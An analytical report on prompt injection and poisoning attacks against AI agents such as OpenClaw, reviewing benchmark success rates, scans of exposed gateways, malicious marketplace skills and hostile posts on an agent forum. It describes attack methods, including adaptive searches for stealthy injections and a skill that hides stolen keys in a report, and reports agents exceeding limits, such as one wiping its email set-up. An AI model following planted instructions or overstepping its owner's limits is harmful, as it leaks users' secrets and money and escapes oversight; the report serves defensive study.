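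None of this would have helped at the gym or in the meltdown experiment, and neither would injection filters, because the instructions came from the real owner. The limit has to be one that the agent can't change. The gym's server could have enforced the booking window and checked who owned each reservation, which would have stopped any agent or person from doing what Andrew's agent reportedly did. Owners can take away administrator rights that their agents don't need, but they can't fix other people's websites, so an agent may always come across a limit that is stated but not enforced.

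In those cases, something has to stop the agent after it meets an obstacle and before it gets around it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors Anthropic's own tests for attempts to escape the test environment or probe it aggressively. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a monitor may be less useful against a false police tip, since filling in a form is normal for an agent. A simpler safeguard would require approval before an agent submits anything to an organisation it hasn't dealt with before.

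Jha and colleagues considered ending a task after an unusual number of steps, because runs with meltdowns were longer on average. In a preliminary analysis, they found that this made the agents much less useful, since harmless persistence also takes extra steps. Whatever the stopping rule, the gateway should keep its own log of tool calls, because the agents leave so much out of their reports.

One case from the laboratory combined both failures. A non-owner told Ash a secret by email and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting mail, so it reset its whole email set-up after she had approved the idea twice. Chris had to reinstall the mail program, and the message was still in the mailbox at the provider. An identity check would have blocked her request, but Chris would have passed it, and Ash might still have wiped the set-up if he had asked it to delete the email.

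## Controlled experiments on how often injection works

The live trial in *Agents of Chaos* couldn't produce an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Controlled experiments can produce one because researchers run an agent through a set of attacks and count both successes and failures. The rates published in 2026 range from 0% to over 90%, and much of that spread comes from how researchers chose the attacks and what they counted as success.

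### How a benchmark is built

A benchmark is a set of test cases that researchers can run on many different agents. Suppose someone wants to turn the theft of Ruth's invoices into a test case. It needs three parts:

- The user task is an ordinary request, such as answering the museum's question about a delivery date.
- The planted instruction is a paragraph in an email that the agent has to read for this task. It tells the agent to forward the invoices to an outside address.
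- The automatic check is a script that inspects the simulated mailbox after the run. It looks for a reply to the museum with the right date, and for a message carrying the invoices to the outside address.

The script scores the two outcomes separately, because an agent can answer the museum and also steal from Ruth in the same run. Utility is researchers' term for the share of user tasks that the agent completes. An agent that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero and a utility of zero, so researchers need both numbers to judge an agent.

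AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) helped establish this design. In its four groups of tasks, the agent operates simulated services through function calls. It is now mainly of historical interest, since Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoRedClaw* that its attacks succeeded no more than 1% of the time against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When OpenClaw ran on the same two models and faced newer attacks that Li's team generated, planted text got into the agent's permanent files in 64.7% and 62.0% of cases, respectively.

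### Attackers who adapt

AgentDojo's attacks have been public for two years, so developers have had time to train models against them or similar ones. The attacks are also fixed, while a real attacker can reword a message after a refusal and try again, so a low success rate on a fixed set probably understates the risk.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts*, measured how much adapting helps. In their tests, the user makes a harmless request, and the attacker can alter only something that the agent uses along the way, such as a file, a memory entry or a skill. Their program, DeepTrap, searches for effective alterations in rounds:

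1. A language model proposes several altered versions.
2. OpenClaw carries out the whole task with each version.
3. Another model, together with some fixed checks, scores each run.
4. DeepTrap keeps the best versions and periodically summarizes what has worked, which guides the next proposals.

The score for a run is

$$J = \lambda_r J_{\text{risk}} + \lambda_t J_{\text{task}} + \lambda_s J_{\text{stealth}},$$

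where the three terms measure whether the harm occurred, whether the user's task still got done and how well hidden the attack was, and the $\lambda$s are weights. In one successful case, a user asked for a readability check on a blog post. The skill that did the checking also copied the machine's secret keys into the report, in a part that doesn't show on screen. The user received a perfectly plausible readability summary.

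Across 42 cases and nine models, the average attack score rose from 0.65 before the search to 0.75 after five rounds. The score is a grade between 0 and 1, not the share of attacks that succeeded. DeepTrap tuned the attacks only to Qwen3.5-Plus, whose score rose the most, by about 0.18. The average increase might have been larger if DeepTrap had tuned attacks to each model.

The grading is also not accurate to two decimal places. Yao and colleagues compared their grading model with a purely mechanical checker, and the two gave almost the same average over all six types of risk. But for attacks hidden in encoded text, the model gave 0.63 and the checker gave 0.83.

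### What happens once an agent's files are poisoned

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini with a live connection to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the computer's files. They designed 12 harmful outcomes, including financial losses, leaks of private data and destroyed files. In most attacks, they first put false content into the files that the agent keeps between sessions, then started a new session and sent a request that could trigger the harmful action.

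The experiment varied the model and the type of file. The table shows attack success rates across 88 cases per model, each run five times. "Memory" means false facts about the owner or the owner's habits. "Identity" covers the files that describe the agent's personality, its owner and its operating rules.

| What was poisoned | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
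| Nothing | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Memory | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |
| Identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Skills | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |

The researchers counted an attack as successful only if they had outside evidence, such as Stripe's confirmation of a refund. If the agent paused to ask for confirmation, they counted the attack as a failure. The first row is based on only 12 cases per model, so the 10% for Opus 4.6 is six of 60 runs.

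Skills were the most effective injection route against Opus 4.6, probably because a skill can contain code that runs on the machine without the model examining it, so the model has no chance to reject it.

These rates are better evidence of the damage a poisoned file can do than of how easily a stranger could poison one. To plant the false memories and identity details, the researchers sent prompts to the agent as its user would. Li and colleagues object that this isn't a natural route for an attacker, and that an agent has little reason to refuse when its user asks it to edit a file. The skill attacks likewise began with the skill already installed.

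### Whether a stranger's text can do the poisoning

Li and colleagues tested the two phases separately. In 150 "inject" cases, the agent starts with clean files, and the attacker's text appears only in material such as an email or webpage. The attack succeeds if that text ends up in the agent's permanent files or the agent installs a malicious skill. Another 150 "trigger" cases start with the text already in the files and test whether a later task leads to harm. The last 30 cases are conventional injections that take effect in the same session.

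These 330 cases were run on seven agent programs with up to four models each. Attacks on OpenClaw succeeded an average of 65.7% of the time in inject cases and 69.2% in trigger cases. The file that sets the agent's personality was the easiest to poison, perhaps because agents treat it as less sensitive. The file of operating instructions did the most harm once poisoned. Skills were usually the hardest to plant, since the agent has to find the package, sometimes download it, and then install it.

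These rates are high partly because the team kept only cases where the attack had already worked in a test. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote each candidate case, and the researchers tried it on OpenClaw running the same model. They kept 20.1% of the inject candidates and 46.1% of the trigger candidates.

A rough correction is possible for GPT-5.4. If the benchmark is typical of the inject cases that survived, then GPT-5.4 would fall for at least

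$$0.201 \times 0.647 \approx 13\%$$

of everything the generator wrote, plus any discarded attacks that would have worked on it. The 13% is closer to what an attacker could expect from a first draft. The 64.7% is closer to what they could expect after testing drafts on their own copy of OpenClaw, which cost the researchers less than ten cents per successful attack.

The 30 conventional cases most resemble the hidden paragraph in Ruth's request for a quotation. OpenAI's coding agent Codex followed the injected instructions in seven of them (23.3%), and Claude Code did so in five (16.7%). With so few cases, Claude Code's result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 35%.

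### The rates that developers publish

AI developers report their own injection tests in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, those for Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 from Digital Applied (2026), and the one for GPT-5.6 Sol from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the share of attacks that failed, so the table shows the remaining share, which succeeded.

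| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, safeguards off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, safeguards off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, safeguards on | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts, safeguards off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
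| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection, average over OpenAI's tests | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.87% |

Opus 4.6 had both the lowest and the highest attack success rates. It resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment, but most attacks eventually succeeded when it operated a graphical interface. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the success rate at 200 attempts by about a quarter. A company that quoted only the coding result would give a very misleading picture of the risk to an agent that uses websites through a graphical interface.

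The risk implied by Fable 5's 0.41% depends on how attempts are counted. If it is the share of individual attempts that succeed, and attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 tries would succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.9959^{200}$, or about 56%. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts works, the same attacker would succeed in only 0.41% of scenarios, so repeated attempts would help very little.

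Comparing rates between system cards is also risky. Opus 4.8 has a higher injection success rate in coding than the older Opus 4.6, which could equally mean that the model got worse or that the attacks got better.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions. The attacks came from GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find such weaknesses. Instructions hidden in emails, webpages and other material succeeded about 75 times as often, so an overall figure for "prompt injection" can hide the problem that matters for agents. TechRepublic cautions that these figures describe OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

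Outside attackers provide a check on tests that developers design themselves. Gray Swan, which runs public contests in attacking AI models, also has a prompt injection benchmark. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with different safeguards, had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on it. This result on one benchmark doesn't show how the model would fare against contestants who could invent new attacks for it.

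All these figures describe models that their developers have since replaced or improved. Anthropic announced its newest models on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) eight days later. The rates in the table do not apply to those models or to Google's Gemini 4.

### One hostile post at every check-in

A rate per attempt says little until it is combined with the number of attempts an agent will meet. At OpenClaw's default heartbeat interval, an agent checks in 48 times a day. Suppose Ruth's agent looks at the translators' forum at each check-in and reads one hostile post each time, and suppose each post has a 1% chance of hijacking it. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one hijacking within a day is

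$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{48} = 1 - 0.99^{48} \approx 38\%.$$

The result depends heavily on how many hostile posts there are. If only two of the 48 check-ins include a hostile post, the chance falls to about 2%.

Independence is a strong assumption too, and it can make the estimate too high. Suppose that 1% is an average, in which one post in a hundred always works on this agent and the other 99 never do. If the agent reads the same post at every check-in, the chance of a hijacking is still 1% at the end of the day. More generally, if $q$ is the success rate of a particular post and the agent keeps meeting that same post, then

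$$1 - \mathbb{E}\left[(1-q)^n\right] \le 1 - \left(1 - \mathbb{E}[q]\right)^n,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over posts and $n$ is the number of readings. Variation between posts makes repeated exposure less dangerous than the simple formula suggests.

The attack success rate against Opus 4.6 was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. If the attempts were independent, it would have reached about 79% after eight attempts and practically 100% after 200. Presumably some test scenarios were easy to attack, while nearly every attack failed in others.

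Chance still affects whether a repeated attack works. Li and colleagues kept an injection case only if it had worked on OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro. When they ran the finished benchmark on the same combination, 18.7% of those attacks failed.

The estimate can also be too low. Attackers can learn from failures, and an agent with a memory can be weakened by attacks that it appears to have resisted. Walsh's false claim about the owner's address, for example, entered OpenClaw's long-term memory only after the third email. If Ruth's agent faced a 1% risk for the first 24 check-ins and a 5% risk for the rest, the chance of a hijacking would be

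$$1 - 0.99^{24} \times 0.95^{24} \approx 77\%,$$

about twice the original estimate.

The same problem arises when combining the success rates of a poisoning attack's two phases. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, Opus 4.6 accepted 65.4% of attempts to poison its identity files. When the researchers forced the poisoning to succeed, the harmful action followed in 60.8% of cases. Multiplying these rates gives 39.8%, but the complete attack worked only 33.1% of the time. One possible reason is that Opus 4.6 more readily accepted the less dangerous changes.

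### Whether stronger models resist better

*Your Agent, Their Asset* provides evidence that stronger models are more resistant to attack. Opus 4.6, which Wang and colleagues consider the most capable of the four models tested, had the lowest attack success rate in every condition. But poisoning still more than tripled the success rate of attacks against it, and its lead over GPT-5.4 almost disappeared when the attack came through a skill.

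Li and colleagues found no such consistent ranking. In OpenClaw, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the hardest of the four models to poison, with a poisoning rate of 54.7%, but once its files were poisoned it acted on them in 72.0% of cases. GPT-5.4 was poisoned more often (64.7%) but acted on the poisoned files less often (44.7%). The two studies also disagree about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was clearly the most vulnerable to poisoning in the live experiment but did slightly better than GPT-5.4 in Li's inject cases. The different attack routes may explain this, because a model can readily follow instructions that seem to come from its user and still resist those on a webpage.

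A newer model from the same developer does not always do better, either. On tests of coding and computer use, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored between two of its predecessors, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. The indirect injection rates that TechRepublic and Cross report for OpenAI's models did fall, from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol, though the two sets of tests may have differed.

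A more capable model may be better at spotting a trick, but it is also better at carrying out a complicated instruction. Yao and colleagues suggest that many successful attacks require the agent both to accept the attacker's text and to plan the harmful action, so an attack on a weak model may fail simply because the model can't carry it out. In Li's inject cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed slightly more of the user tasks than GPT-5.4 and fell for more of the attacks, although the selection of cases put DeepSeek at a disadvantage.

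The program that runs a model can affect the inject rate more than the choice of model does. With GPT-5.4, the rate ranged from 9.3% in SeClaw, an agent program built for security, to 65.0% in Codex. Across the four models in OpenClaw, the range was narrower, from 54.7% to 81.3%. Comparisons with the coding agents need care because Li and colleagues tested those agents on only two kinds of file. On those two, Sonnet 4.5 had an average inject rate of 46.7% in OpenClaw and 26.7% in Claude Code, a smaller gap than their overall averages suggest.

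Agents that resisted injection more often completed less of the user's work. SeClaw with GPT-5.4 completed only 39.3% of the user tasks in the inject cases, compared with 76.0% for OpenClaw with the same model. Among the nine models in DeepTrap's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was by far the most resistant, with an average attack score of 0.38. However, it averaged only 0.61 on the user's own tasks, while every other model scored above 0.8. Some of that difference may be sensible caution, since an agent that finds a suspicious instruction in a file has a good reason to stop and ask. Ruth might accept that for a change to her bank details, but she would probably turn the protection off if the agent also left half her ordinary correspondence unfinished.

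## Scans of deployed agents, add-ons and agent forums

Researchers have scanned the internet for reachable agents, audited add-ons and collected posts from Moltbook to see how much danger agents like Ruth's face outside experiments. Their samples are far larger than those in any experiment, but a scan usually shows what an attacker could reach or has tried, not whether an agent followed the attacker's instructions.

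### Counts of reachable gateways

By default, OpenClaw's gateway accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Owners who want to use their agent from anywhere sometimes rent a server and open the gateway's control page to the internet. A scanning company can find these pages by sending requests to every public address and checking the replies for signs of OpenClaw, such as the page's title or browser-tab icon. Many scans try only port 18789, OpenClaw's default.

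Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* and *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) report searches by page title from the first days after the software became famous. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, describes daily scans by the security company Bitsight. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports a live count that kept rising, and Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, gives that count for 12 February. Two later figures, both from Censys data, appear in CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) and in ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026), which is a machine-written summary of an Axios story.

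| Source | Date in 2026 | What the scan counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | Control pages, by title | 21,639 |
| *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | 3 February | Control pages, by title | 17,470 |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | Distinct gateways on the default port, added up over the period | Over 30,000 |
| SecurityScorecard | First 24 hours of its scan | Exposed instances | Over 40,000 |
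| Constantinescu | 12 February | Exposed instances in SecurityScorecard's count | Over 135,000 |
| CyberDesserts | 31 March | Live instances, almost all on the default port | 63,070 |
| ClawBeat | July | Exposed control panels | Over 54,000 |

The July figure comes from a weak source but is consistent with a better one. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys found 113,926 servers running n8n, a program that connects AI models to other services and stores the credentials for them. That was more than twice the number for OpenClaw, the next most exposed product, so OpenClaw's number must have been below 57,000.

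### Why the totals differ

The counts differ partly because the scans identified OpenClaw in different ways. Censys's January search looked for page titles containing the software's two earlier names, so it would have missed pages that already used the new one. Techzine reports that SecurityScorecard's researchers found 24,034 instances by page title but 40,214 by icon. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that those 40,214 instances shared 28,663 internet addresses, so a count of addresses would have been about 29% lower.

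The time window matters too. Bitsight added up every distinct gateway it saw over 13 days, although many owners were starting and stopping servers as they experimented. Suppose 10,000 gateways are online on any given day, and each day 2,000 of them disappear and 2,000 new ones take their place. After 13 days, the cumulative count is

$$10{,}000 + 12 \times 2{,}000 = 34{,}000,$$

although the number online never changed.

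CyberDesserts compares February's count of 135,000 with March's 63,070 and concludes that exposure fell by roughly 53%, which it attributes to security warnings and safer settings. The comparison is shaky because two different companies made the counts and the March search looked for OpenClaw almost entirely on the default port. In early February, only 47.3% of the instances in *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* used that port. If the same share held in March, the total across all ports would have been about $63{,}005 / 0.473 \approx 133{,}000$. If SecurityScorecard's February count covered every port, the difference in method could therefore explain almost all of the fall.

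Some reports give higher figures for OpenClaw. Penligent, a security vendor, cites a report that SecurityScorecard's count later passed 220,000. Claw Times, summarizing a VentureBeat story, gives almost half a million from a live Censys search. That is hard to believe as a count of separate gateways, since Censys found only 267,915 servers exposing AI software of any kind in July. Either OpenClaw's exposure had dropped by nearly 90% by then, or the search counted something else, such as several records for one machine. An earlier preview of the July analysis by Censys (2026) put the total above 294,000 addresses.

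### How many would let a stranger in

Censys found that most of the gateway control pages it could open required a token before they could be used. Versions that predate the OpenClaw name could run without authentication, but the first release under that name removed the option. However, Cruz found that the gateway accepted a single letter as a token, which a stranger could guess almost immediately.

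Owners can also undo the protection by accident. Some put a reverse proxy, a program that passes on requests from outside, on the same machine as the gateway. Every request then reaches the gateway from its own machine, so the gateway may treat a stranger as a local user.

No reliable figure exists for the share of gateways without authentication. HackingPassion, a personal blog, reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, who also found the Moltbook flaw, located more than 1,800 control panels early on and that eight were completely open. That is about 0.4%, but the share could be higher if he didn't test every panel. Tiamat's *OpenClaw Has 42,000+ Exposed Instances and a CVSS 8.8 RCE* repeats a claim that 93% of instances have a critical authentication bypass. That conflicts with Censys's findings, unless "bypass" includes software flaws as well as missing authentication.

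Techzine reports that 12,812 of the 40,214 gateway instances were open to remote code execution, meaning that an attacker could run programs on the machine. That is 32%, or 45% if one divides by the 28,663 addresses instead. SecurityScorecard, which updates its dashboard every 15 minutes, puts the share at 35.4%. These percentages don't measure how many machines a stranger could enter without any action by the owner, because the best-known flaw works only if the owner opens a malicious link.

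Attackers look for these gateways. Cruz quotes someone who put a decoy on the default port and saw the first probes within minutes. Some contained prompt injections, but the more skilled attackers ignored the model and tried to get past the gateway's authentication. According to CyberDesserts, 9,993 addresses were probing that port on 31 March, and a monitoring company classed 3,282 of them as malicious. Other software also uses the port, so not all of these addresses were targeting OpenClaw.

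A scan can't find agents behind a firewall. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* acknowledges the same limit in its own count. Agents behind a firewall are safer from direct attack on the gateway, but not from injection. If Ruth closes her control page to the internet, her agent drops out of every count in the table, but it still reads strangers' email with the same access token.

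### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Attackers can also reach agents through skills that owners install themselves, without having to find a gateway. The security company Koi audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%. *ASTELD* (Li et al.) reports that the total later reached 1,184 as the investigation of the ClawHavoc campaign widened. The wider investigation presumably covered more skills, so 1,184 can't be treated as a share of the original 2,857.

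Malicious skills posed as useful tools. Qi and colleagues describe some that read private configuration files and sent the API keys in them to outside servers. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that catalogues attacks, describes a demonstration in which a researcher hid an instruction inside a skill. An agent that followed the instruction ran code on the user's machine. MITRE (2026) points out that such a skill doesn't need to break into the system, because it can get the agent to carry out the attack.

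The same researcher exploited weaknesses in an API to make the skill look trustworthy, and it recorded more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. If those weaknesses let him inflate the download counter, far fewer than 4,000 people may have installed it. Either way, the recorded count would have given owners who chose skills by popularity good reason to pick this one.

Other audits report higher percentages because they count something broader. Qi and colleagues cite a study of 31,132 skills in which 26.1% had at least one vulnerability. The most common types included ways to leak data (13.3%) and ways to gain extra privileges (11.8%). CyberDesserts cites the security company Snyk's finding that 36% of available skills carried a prompt injection risk. Neither figure measures how many skills were malicious, because an author can write a vulnerable skill by accident.

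When OpenClaw's marketplace opened to outside contributors in early 2026, the project had no security response team and didn't require anyone to review a skill's code, according to Li and colleagues. Eykholt and colleagues found that OpenClaw was scanning skills for malicious code by February. Malicious skills still got through, and in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported another group on 25 June, including two that delivered programs that steal information from Macs. A scan for harmful code can also miss a skill whose harmful part is a sentence in ordinary English.

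### Why a skill gets the agent's whole authority

Suppose Ruth installs a skill that converts her invoices into other currencies, which requires looking up exchange rates and doing some arithmetic. On a phone, she would choose which permissions to give a new app, but a skill typically has no account, token or list of permissions of its own. Its text enters the agent's context as instructions that Ruth chose to install, so the model has little basis for treating it as untrusted. If the skill includes code and the agent runs it outside a sandbox, the operating system gives that code the same access as a program Ruth runs herself.

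The currency skill can therefore use all the agent's privileges, although its job needs almost none of them. It could copy the folder of credentials. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), a study of security reports about OpenClaw, found that 35.3% of the weaknesses it classified were failures of access control and only 11.7% were in how the agent executes things. It still rates the execution weaknesses as high-impact, because untrusted skills can inherit the agent's privileges.

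The danger grows with each installation. If Ruth had picked five skills at random from the 2,857 that Koi audited, the chance of getting at least one malicious skill would have been about

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{341}{2857}\right)^5 \approx 47\%.$$

People don't choose skills at random, and most malicious ones may have had few users, so a user's real risk was probably lower than random choice would imply. But one malicious skill is enough to cause harm, since it has the same access as all the others.

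### Planted instructions on web pages

An agent can also encounter an attacker's text without installing anything. In 2026, the security company Zscaler reported on web pages with planted instructions for agents to make cryptocurrency payments. Such pages show that somebody is trying the attack on the public web, but scanning them reveals nothing about the agents that visit.

Many cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a public ledger, so an investigator who finds instructions on a page to pay a cryptocurrency address can check whether that address has received money. The ledger wouldn't show whether an agent or a person had paid. The instructions could also have had other effects, such as making an agent reveal a password, even if no payment was recorded.

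The web also provides no data on how many pages agents read, or which ones, so a count of hostile pages means little. Moltbook is a better place to measure hostile content because its posts are public and intended for agents.

### What the Moltbook studies counted

Four studies collected posts from the site's first weeks. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, searched for words that typically appear in instructions. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, matched posts and comments against patterns typical of attacks. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) used a language model to sort posts into categories of harm. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, searched for personal data and secrets to remove before publishing the collection.

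| Study | Period in 2026 | Sample | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manik and Wang | Early in the year | 39,026 posts | Posts with instruction words | 18.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January to 5 February | 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments | Matches with attack patterns | About 4% |
| 10a Labs | 28 January to 13 February | 228,684 posts | Toxic, manipulative or malicious posts | 18.28% |
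| 10a Labs | 28 January to 13 February | 228,684 posts | Malicious posts only | 1.48% |
| Brach and colleagues | 27 January to 7 February | 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments | Text fields with personal data or secrets | 0.47% |

The two figures near 18% are similar by coincidence. The 18.4% measures how often members gave any sort of advice, because Manik and Wang's word list includes "use", "run", "should" and "how to", and a single match is enough for a post to count. The list would catch a post saying that agents should thank their owners but miss an injection phrased as a plain statement of fact.

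Most of the 18.28% isn't an attempt to take over an agent either. It includes insults (3.7%) and manipulative rhetoric (12.88%), such as false claims of authority or urgency. 10a Labs' reviewers disagreed with the model most often over manipulation, and the company warns that this category may include too many posts. The malicious category is more reliable because a security specialist checked its posts.

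The malicious posts show several ways to abuse an agent's privileges:

- Some offered a new skill or a "citizenship" and asked the agent to install a package, which could give the attacker lasting control of the machine.
- Some asked for API keys outright.
- Some offered free access to an expensive model through a proxy, whose operator could then read everything the agent sent and alter the answers.
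- Some imitated system messages to make agents vote for a post or follow an account.

The 1.48% could still be too low. On 31 January, two accounts that one person probably controlled published 1,884 posts with a hidden injection meant to get votes and follows. The classifier probably put most of these posts outside the malicious category. All 1,884 would have made up 56% of that category, but its largest cluster of similar posts accounts for only 6.13%. Adding all 1,884 would raise the malicious share to about 2.3%.

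Zhang and colleagues count 15,915 matches for attack patterns, about 3.3% of the posts and comments in their data. Of those matches, 61.5% were what they call API injection, 31.9% were social engineering, which persuades the reader instead of imitating a command, and 3.7% (about 590) were conventional prompt injections. Some matches may be discussions of attacks, because pattern matching can't reliably tell the two apart and security was a popular topic on the site.

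Some members gave away secrets without any sign of an attack. Brach and colleagues found passwords, API keys and cryptocurrency wallet recovery phrases in public posts. Zhang and colleagues found 572 strings that looked like API keys, though some may be invented examples. The members published the secrets themselves, so closing Moltbook's exposed database couldn't have prevented these leaks.

### How other agents replied

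Zhang and colleagues classed 7.5% of replies to the attack posts as defensive, such as warnings, and 4.9% as compliant. Another 17% discussed the post as a philosophical question, and most of the rest were neutral. Manik and Wang found that posts with instruction words drew a higher proportion of cautionary replies than other posts did, although endorsements outnumbered warnings in their data overall.

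None of this shows what the agents did. An agent can reply "I'll try this" and take no action, or install a malicious skill and write nothing. Manik and Wang acknowledge that they don't know whether any agent carried out an instruction, so the 4.9% isn't an attack success rate. Their method also treats words such as "unsafe" and "risky" in a reply as signs of an objection, so it would count an agent that agreed with a security warning as objecting to it.

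One post came closer to a real test by including an instruction, in text that browsers don't display, for any agent that read it to reply with the word "pineapple" and its username. Such a reply would be good evidence that the agent had followed a hidden instruction, though only a harmless one.

Zhang and colleagues also report that attack posts scored six times as high as normal ones on average, and conclude that the site rewarded attacks. The average is misleading because a few posts dominate it. The four highest-scoring posts had almost 2.8 million points between them, more than half of all the points the attack posts could have received. The top one had 730,718 votes, about 27 times the number of agents in the data. Another post on the site published a method for casting many votes at once, so these scores may reflect the voting system more than what agents liked. Comment counts, which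 a voting flaw wouldn't affect, differed less, averaging 8.0 for attack posts and 3.8 for the others.

### How much people wrote or steered

There is good evidence that people wrote or directed much of the content on Moltbook. Activity followed the business hours of North America and Europe, and 3,734 of the 27,269 agents that Zhang and colleagues studied (13.7%) showed signs of belonging to a coordinated group. The two accounts behind the hidden injections published 7,179 posts in one day, including 4,999 in a single minute. If all of those posts counted as harmful, one person may have produced 17% of the harmful posts in the 10a Labs data. Manik and Wang's statement that their archive contains no human-written content is therefore very doubtful.

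10a Labs argues that an instruction to install malware is just as dangerous to an agent reading the forum whether a person or another agent posted it. This seems right, and attackers are usually people anyway. Doubt about who wrote the posts therefore does little to weaken the estimate that between 1% and 3% of them were malicious. But one busy spammer can change that rate so much in a day that it is a poor forecast for any other forum.

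The objection is much stronger against claims about how agents behave. An owner may have told an agent to warn others about security, and one owner with 100 accounts can supply 100 similar replies. The median time to a first comment was 16 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' data and 34 seconds in Brach and colleagues', which suggests that software wrote most of the first replies. But that software could as easily be a simple script as a language model. Manik and Wang see the beginnings of self-regulation among agents in the cautionary replies, but distinguishing this from owners' preferences would require a record of each agent's instructions.

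### Instructions that copy themselves

A malicious post is more dangerous if the agents that obey it also repeat it. An attacker with a shared cloud role can move from one agent to the next but has to carry out each move, whereas a self-copying instruction could keep spreading after the attacker has left.

A self-copying instruction can spread only if it enters an agent's context and the model follows it. The agent then needs the privilege to write somewhere that other agents read, such as a forum, a mailbox or a shared document. The copy must also include the command to copy it again. An agent that summarizes the post in its own words may drop that command, and an agent running on a different model may ignore it.

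Epidemiologists use a reproduction number to describe whether an infection grows, and the same idea applies here. Suppose each affected agent posts $c$ copies before its owner stops it, $r$ new agents read each copy, and a reader has a chance $p$ of obeying and becoming affected in turn. Then each affected agent affects on average

$$R = c \times r \times p$$

others. The instruction tends to die out if $R$ is below 1 and can spread widely if $R$ is above 1.

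Suppose Ruth's agent posts a copy of the instruction every four hours for a day, ten new agents read each copy, and one reader in 100 obeys. Then $R = 6 \times 10 \times 0.01 = 0.6$, and an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches $1/(1-0.6) = 2.5$ agents on average, including the first. But if the instruction gets into the agent's memory and Ruth doesn't notice for a week, there are 42 copies and $R$ is 4.2. So an attack that almost always fails can still spread if agents post often and keep what they read in memory. These numbers are invented, and the formula overstates the spread once most readers have already seen the text.

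*Prompt Infection*, a 2024 paper by Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari, demonstrated self-copying instructions in the laboratory, in groups of agents that pass work to one another. A planted instruction made one agent repeat the instruction in its output, which the next agent then read as input. The models tested are now old, and agents in such a group have to read one another's output, whereas a forum post may go unread.

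In *Agents of Chaos*, Ash completed one step of this process when it shared, unprompted, the link to its constitution, which an outsider had written. But the text contained no instruction to copy it, so it wasn't self-spreading.

The Moltbook studies don't establish that any instruction spread from agent to agent by making its readers copy it. Identical posts aren't enough evidence, because one owner can produce them. For example, Zhang and colleagues found the same text about creating a cryptocurrency token 2,411 times under 136 names, but they attribute it to a single operation. 10a Labs didn't try to measure whether posts compromised their readers, and it leaves the spread of instructions among agents to future research. To confirm a case, investigators would need logs from agents with unrelated owners, showing that each agent read a copy before it posted one.

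The forum's structure may have made it harder for instructions to spread between agents. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 88.8% of comments replied directly to a post, and 0.09% were two or more levels below those. An instruction that depended on a long chain of replies would soon have stopped reaching new agents, but one that made agents publish new posts wouldn't have had this problem.

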